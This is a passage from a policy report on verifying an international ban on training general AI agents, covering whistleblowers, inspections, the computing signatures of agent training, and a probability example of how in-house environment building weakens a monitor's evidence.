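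However, if developers have to make detailed declarations, partial knowledge can be enough to expose a false one. If a company declares that it makes only coding tasks, the insurance adjuster knows this is false, even if she doesn't know what the whole project is for. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who is unaware of any violation may still know something that contradicts the employer's declaration. If companies had to declare the fields in which they make tasks, hundreds of people with partial knowledge would therefore become useful witnesses.

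AI is a more serious threat to evidence from staff. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who develop AI, though they think some would remain as managers, data-centre workers and overseers. Environment building is already moving toward smaller teams, as General Reasoning shows. If eight people know about a breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the monitor has at most an 8% chance of hearing about it from them.

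Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone would have to remove that training before using the AI for a breach, and that person would be another potential witness. The idea depends on models following such training reliably, which developers can't yet guarantee.

### What the law offers employees who report

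American law protects AI workers unevenly. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An accountant who revealed that her employer had 4,000 bookkeeping tasks could not count on this law to protect her.

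Most other states protect only people who report violations of the law, though Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception. In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

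No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

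That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Their amendment also covers contractors, which matters here because many task writers are not employees. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described both measures, and a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, as proposals.

An agreement could solve part of this problem. Existing law often doesn't protect AI workers because the dangers they want to report are not yet illegal. If a country wrote a ban on general agents into law, anyone reporting a breach would be reporting a legal violation, which most state laws already protect. Contractors might still lack protection.

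Staff would also still fear losing money if they spoke out. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill. A tutor paid $45 an hour has less to lose than an engineer with shares, but probably also knows less.

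Rewards could make reporting more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts that three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A similar share of a large fine could exceed the equity an AI engineer would give up by reporting.

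None of these laws would help someone inside another country's secret programme. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such people asylum. They also worry that a state could watch employees or block their messages, so they propose that the employer regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the monitor controls. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that anyone with something to report would not stand out.

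### What an inspector could ask for

Inspections could reveal a company's plans more directly than adverts and Reddit do. Wasil and colleagues propose visits to AI developers that include interviews with key staff, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. The visits are meant to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, but they could also cover reinforcement-learning environments.

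| Request | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of staff and contractors | Which professions the company employs to write tasks | The professionals may be improving a permitted chatbot |
| Task repositories | The fields, the number of tasks and when staff made them | A company can own tasks without training on them |
| Training logs | Which tasks the model practised, and how often | The developer keeps the logs and could alter them |
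| Interviews | Whether staff describe the same work as the records | Loyal staff may lie |

The requests are much more useful together. If the payroll includes 25 nurses but the repository contains no nursing tasks, the inspector can ask the nurses what they wrote last month. If a developer claims it used its tasks only for testing, the inspector can check the training logs, which should show whether the program changed the model's weights after scoring the attempts. Finance and procurement staff are also worth interviewing, because they may have seen payments for every profession even if each task writer knew about only one.

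Developers would object that a task repository reveals their research priorities. The rush to leave Scale after the Meta deal suggests the fear is genuine. Baker and colleagues describe a way to limit what a monitor learns. The developer puts selected records on a computer, such as a list of projects and how much computing each one used. An employee checks the entries about her own work while representatives of the developer and the monitor supervise without seeing the screen. She can then report a discrepancy without the monitor reading the records. The two sides would also agree beforehand which questions the monitor may ask.

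Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, because they need no new technology. They are less sure how well these methods would work against a government that divided the work carefully and chose loyal people.

On-site visits may also be too infrequent to catch a breach early. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. It recommends continuous remote monitoring of computing as the main check, with inspections as a second layer. Inspections could be routine, or triggered by a state's request or an anomaly in the data. The paper proposes making some triggers automatic because states rarely demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. Its proposed triggers concern computing, but a monitor could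 add others, such as a developer ending its vendor contracts while hiring professionals in many fields.

The inspectorate would need people who understand environments, and they are expensive. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Anthropic offers $500,000 to $850,000 for its Universes job. An inspector without that expertise could count nursing tasks but might not be able to tell whether a set of generated tool environments would train a narrow assistant or a general agent.

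Inspectors have a harder time getting access when the developer is a state. Wasil and colleagues warn that inspections of AI developers can miss work at an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. A tax authority whose officials write training tasks for a government model might never appear on the inspectors' list, so the agreement would have to give inspectors access to public bodies as well as AI companies.

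## What the computing reveals, and how much evidence a monitor loses

A developer that builds its own environments still has to run them. During training, many copies of a model work in thousands of sandboxes at once, which produces a recognisable pattern of computing whoever made the environments. A monitor with access to the computers could detect this pattern, but training a permitted coding assistant produces the same one. A vendor's order book provides more specific evidence because it lists the fields of work an agent is meant to learn.

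### The pattern of agent training

Agent training uses AI chips to run the model and update its weights, and ordinary processors to run the sandboxes. The model writes a command, the sandbox carries it out, and the sandbox then waits while the model reads the result and writes the next command.

The most detailed public measurements come from Amazon. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for the company's own training. Over two weeks in October 2026, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents, or about 26,000 per run. Up to 432 of Nvidia's B200 AI chips were active at once.

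The requests came in bursts because the training program starts several attempts at the same task together. One run started 64 attempts within a second. When two runs started at the same time, requests reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second for that group of runs. After each attempt, the program opened a fresh sandbox with the same software to test the agent's code.

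Sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. In a separate sample, they used only about a tenth of the processor capacity reserved for them. Few ordinary programs leave so much reserved capacity idle.

The AI chips spend much of their time generating text. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generation took 49–58% of each training step for a 32-billion-parameter model that used no sandboxes. *ROSE* (2026) puts the share above 70% for agents. Most of Amazon's runs used 16 chips, eight to generate text and eight to update the model.

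The last part of the pattern is frequent weight updates. Amazon's program usually updated the model after 32 attempts, eight at each of four tasks, and a run made 50 or 300 updates. After each update, the program has to send the new weights to the chips that generate text. A company that only serves a finished model to customers has no reason to send new weights repeatedly.

### How large the footprint is

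Sandman's peak was 11,858 sandboxes at once, during a later expansion of its production jobs. Amazon's default sandbox has two virtual processors (shares of a physical processor) and 8 GiB of memory. At that size, the peak would have required:

- 11,858 × 2 = about 23,700 virtual processors
- 11,858 × 8 = about 95,000 GiB of memory

That is all the processors in about 250 of Amazon's servers. The sandboxes at the real peak requested far less, about 1,190 virtual processors and 1,480 GiB of memory in total, because each had only a tenth of a virtual processor and 128 MiB. In the two-week campaigns, the busiest group of runs needed up to 1,728 rollouts at a time, which would take about 3,460 virtual processors and 13,800 GiB of memory at the default size.

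DeepSeek works on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform divided into units of about 160 servers. One unit creates about 3 million sandboxes a day, roughly what Amazon created in two weeks, and has run about 380,000 at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on this platform, reports demand for "millions of concurrent sandbox instances" during training.

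A monitor would struggle to set a threshold based on memory or processors. Agents that call simple tools need much smaller sandboxes than agents that operate a desktop, and engineers keep finding ways to shrink both. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lets several rollouts share one running copy of a program while keeping each rollout's data separate. This cut memory per environment 9.2-fold without lowering the agents' success rates. Developers will want such savings simply to reduce costs, so the hardware needed for a given amount of training will probably keep shrinking.

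### What the pattern does not reveal

The number of sandboxes a developer runs does not show how many environments it has. Each Amazon run used only 24 to 88 task images, which are saved copies of the software from which sandboxes start, and the program started hundreds of sandboxes from each image. A developer with 88 coding tasks could run as many sandboxes at once as a developer with 50,000 office tasks.

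The pattern also doesn't show where the tasks came from. Amazon produced all of it in 122 runs, every one using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of GitHub issues that any developer can download.

An inspector who could examine the stored images would learn much more. In one week of early 2026, DeepSeek's platform used more than 150,000 task workspaces, each holding the files for a task. An inspector could count these and open a sample to see whether they contained code repositories or company accounts. DeepSeek's researchers also built an internal system to track environments and check their quality, which an inspector could use as an inventory. DeepSeek's agents build environments on the same platform, because making so many by hand is impractical. An inspector would therefore have to look for records of how each environment was made before concluding that a large collection came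 from vendors.

The type of sandbox gives a rougher clue to what a developer is training agents to do. DeepSeek runs most coding tasks in containers, which share the host's operating system. It uses small virtual machines for computer-use tasks, and full ones for Android and other complete operating systems. Large numbers of sandboxes with screens would suggest a developer was training agents to operate programs as people do. But DeepSeek also uses containers for general tool use, so an office agent that works entirely through tools could look like a coding agent until someone opened the files.

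### Who could see the pattern

A cloud provider that rents out both AI chips and ordinary servers can see how much of each a customer uses and when. It could notice bursts of small sandboxes beside busy AI chips without reading the customer's data. The provider sees much less if the developer has its own data centres. DeepSeek, for example, runs its steady workload on its own machines and sends some new sandboxes to the cloud when those machines are more than 80% full.

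Some companies rent out ready-made sandboxes, and they would know a customer's scale almost as well as an environment vendor does. Amazon's team started with one of Amazon's own hosted sandbox services, but it had a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous sessions and didn't accept custom task images, so the team built Sandman. Large developers will often have similar reasons to run their own sandboxes.

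Without a provider's records, a monitor would probably need to inspect the data centre on site. Amazon's sandboxes cost only an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the AI chips they served, so the data centre's electricity use would be unlikely to reveal them. An on-site inspector could ask for the scheduling records. DeepSeek's platform already counts running sandboxes by user and by task, because it uses those counts to place new ones. As with training logs, however, the developer keeps these records and could alter them.

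Physical measurements depend less on the developer's honesty. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The weight update made training especially easy to recognise.

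The tests used fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. An agent-training run divides its work among chips, and the chips that only generate rollouts would presumably look like they were running inference. In most of Amazon's runs, half the chips would do only this. An inspector who measured just one or two chips could miss the ones updating the model.

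Training and inference are also becoming less distinct. ROSE runs rollouts on chips that also serve customers, which makes better use of expensive hardware but mixes the two patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifying workloads may become less reliable as training and inference become more alike.

### Innocent activities that look similar

Several ordinary activities share parts of the pattern:

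| Activity | Bursts of similar sandboxes | Long waits for a model | Repeated weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a permitted coding assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a finished agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents working for customers | Less likely | Yes | No |
| Automated software testing | Yes | No | No |
| Training a model to answer mathematics questions | Few or none | No | Yes |

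Software testing is the easiest to rule out, because its sandboxes run tests without waiting for a model. Sandboxes for customers' agents do wait, but each customer brings different files, and demand probably follows the working day.

Evaluation is harder to distinguish from training. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's evaluations follow much the same path as its training, except that the company uses the results to measure the model instead of changing it. A monitor who saw only the sandboxes could mistake a large round of testing for training. Seeing the weight updates as well would show which it was.

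An inspector cannot tell a general agent from a permitted coding assistant using any of the measurements in the table. To tell them apart, the inspector needs the contents of the environments or evidence of what the finished model can do.

### What a model's skills reveal

If a new model is suddenly much better at using a particular program, its developer may have trained it on that program or on a copy. Kourabi and Patel attribute advertised improvements in making PowerPoint presentations and Excel sheets directly to additional reinforcement learning. Anyone with access to a released model can test its skills, so this evidence is unusually easy to collect.

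It reveals little about purchases, however. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model matches leading closed models on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits essentially all the gains from post-training to better tasks and environments, which DeepSeek's automated pipelines produced. Employees and outside partners used the model in their daily work and voluntarily returned records of that use. The pipelines then built imitation tools that accept the same commands as the real business software, and tasks based on the model's failures. DeepSeek also trained the model to work inside several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By this account, the model learned both office work and the use of a competitor's product through in-house training.

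A model can also become good at a program without practising on it. Avalon-M1, which Zarov and colleagues trained, improved on benchmarks it was not trained on. Manuals in the pretraining data can help, and so can imitating a stronger model, as Xiaomi's small model did.

A monitor could reduce these problems by comparing a model's performance on similar programs. Suppose the model handles one hospital's record system easily but fails at a competing system with the same functions. Practice on a replica would explain the gap, but so would better public documentation for the first system, which the monitor would also have to check.

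For the agreement, a model's broad skill matters more than where the skill came from. If a released model can reliably complete accounting, legal and administrative jobs by itself, the monitor has direct evidence of a general agent and hardly needs to know who made its training tasks. But the monitor can get this evidence only after training has succeeded, and can't get it at all if the developer keeps a forbidden agent for internal work.

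### How much the purchase signal loses

The following example uses assumed numbers to show how much evidence a monitor loses when developers build environments in-house. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are secretly training general agents. Before looking at any evidence, a monitor should give each company a 10% chance of being a violator.

Suppose that 80% of violators buy environments from vendors. So do 20% of compliant companies, for coding assistants and other permitted systems. The monitor then sees 260 buyers:

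- 80 are violators and 180 are compliant, so a buyer has an 80/260 = 31% chance of being a violator.
- Of the 740 companies that buy nothing, 20 are violators, so each has a 20/740 = 2.7% chance.

Both results are useful. A purchase triples the monitor's suspicion, and a lack of purchases cuts it by almost three quarters.

Now suppose that 70% of the 80 violators who would have bought environments build everything in-house instead. That is 56 companies, which leaves 24 violators among the buyers and moves the other 56 into the group that buys nothing:

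- A buyer now has a 24/204 = 11.8% chance of being a violator.
- A company that buys nothing has a 76/796 = 9.5% chance.

Both figures are close to the original 10%, so the monitor learns almost nothing from purchases. Not all of the signal's value has to disappear for this to happen, because compliant companies keep buying and obscure the few violators who still do. The result depends heavily on how many violators switch:

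| Share of buying violators who switch to in-house building | Chance of a violation if the company buys nothing | Chance if it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 31% |
| 25% | 5.3% | 25% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 18% |
| 70% | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| 75% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 11.3% | 4.3% |

At 75%, violators and compliant companies buy equally often, so a monitor learns nothing from a purchase. Above 75%, a purchase is evidence of compliance, because the companies still using vendors are mostly compliant.

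The monitor can recover some of the lost evidence by counting only broad orders, which cover many professions. Suppose that only 5% of compliant companies place such orders, and that all 24 of the violators who still buy do so. A company that places a broad order then has a 24/69 = 35% chance of being in violation, compared with 31% in the original example. But a company that places no broad order still has an 8.2% chance, compared with 2.7% originally. In-house building mainly makes the absence of orders much less reassuring, while an order for legal, medical and accounting tasks remains a good reason to investigate.

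### Adding a second signal

The computing pattern could restore much of that reassurance. Suppose inspectors detect large-scale agent training at 90% of violators and 30% of compliant companies. Suppose also that the two signals are independent, which means that within each group, companies that buy environments are no more likely to show the pattern than companies that don't. With 70% of the buying violators working in-house, the chances of a violation become:

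| | Agent training detected | Agent training not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys environments | 29% | 1.9% |
| Company buys nothing | 24% | 1.5% |

When the only evidence was that the developer had bought nothing, the chance of a violation was 9.5%. If inspectors also find no agent training, the chance falls to 1.5%, below the 2.7% that the purchase signal originally gave. If they find agent training, the chance rises to 24%, enough to justify opening the task images. Broad recruitment of professionals could raise or lower the figure further.

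The independence assumption is probably false. Compliant companies that buy environments mostly do so because they train agents, so they should show the computing pattern more often than other compliant companies. In the extreme case, all 180 compliant buyers would show it, and only 90 of the 270 compliant companies that show it would be ones that buy no environments.

If the violators' figures stay the same, a company that trains agents but buys nothing then has a 43% chance of being a violator, compared with 11% for one that trains agents and buys environments. Agent training without purchases is more suspicious in this case because few compliant companies would train that way. It isn't proof, because a company can also train agents on public task sets, and Amazon did 122 runs on one of them.

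The two signals would also require different numbers of inspections. In the original example, inspecting every buyer would take 260 inspections and find 80 of the 100 violators, provided each inspection got the right answer. Inspecting every company with the computing pattern would take 360 and find 90. The success rate is similar, and it doesn't depend on where companies get their environments. But the monitor would first need access to data centres or cloud records for all 1,000 companies, while a few vendors could have supplied the purchase records.
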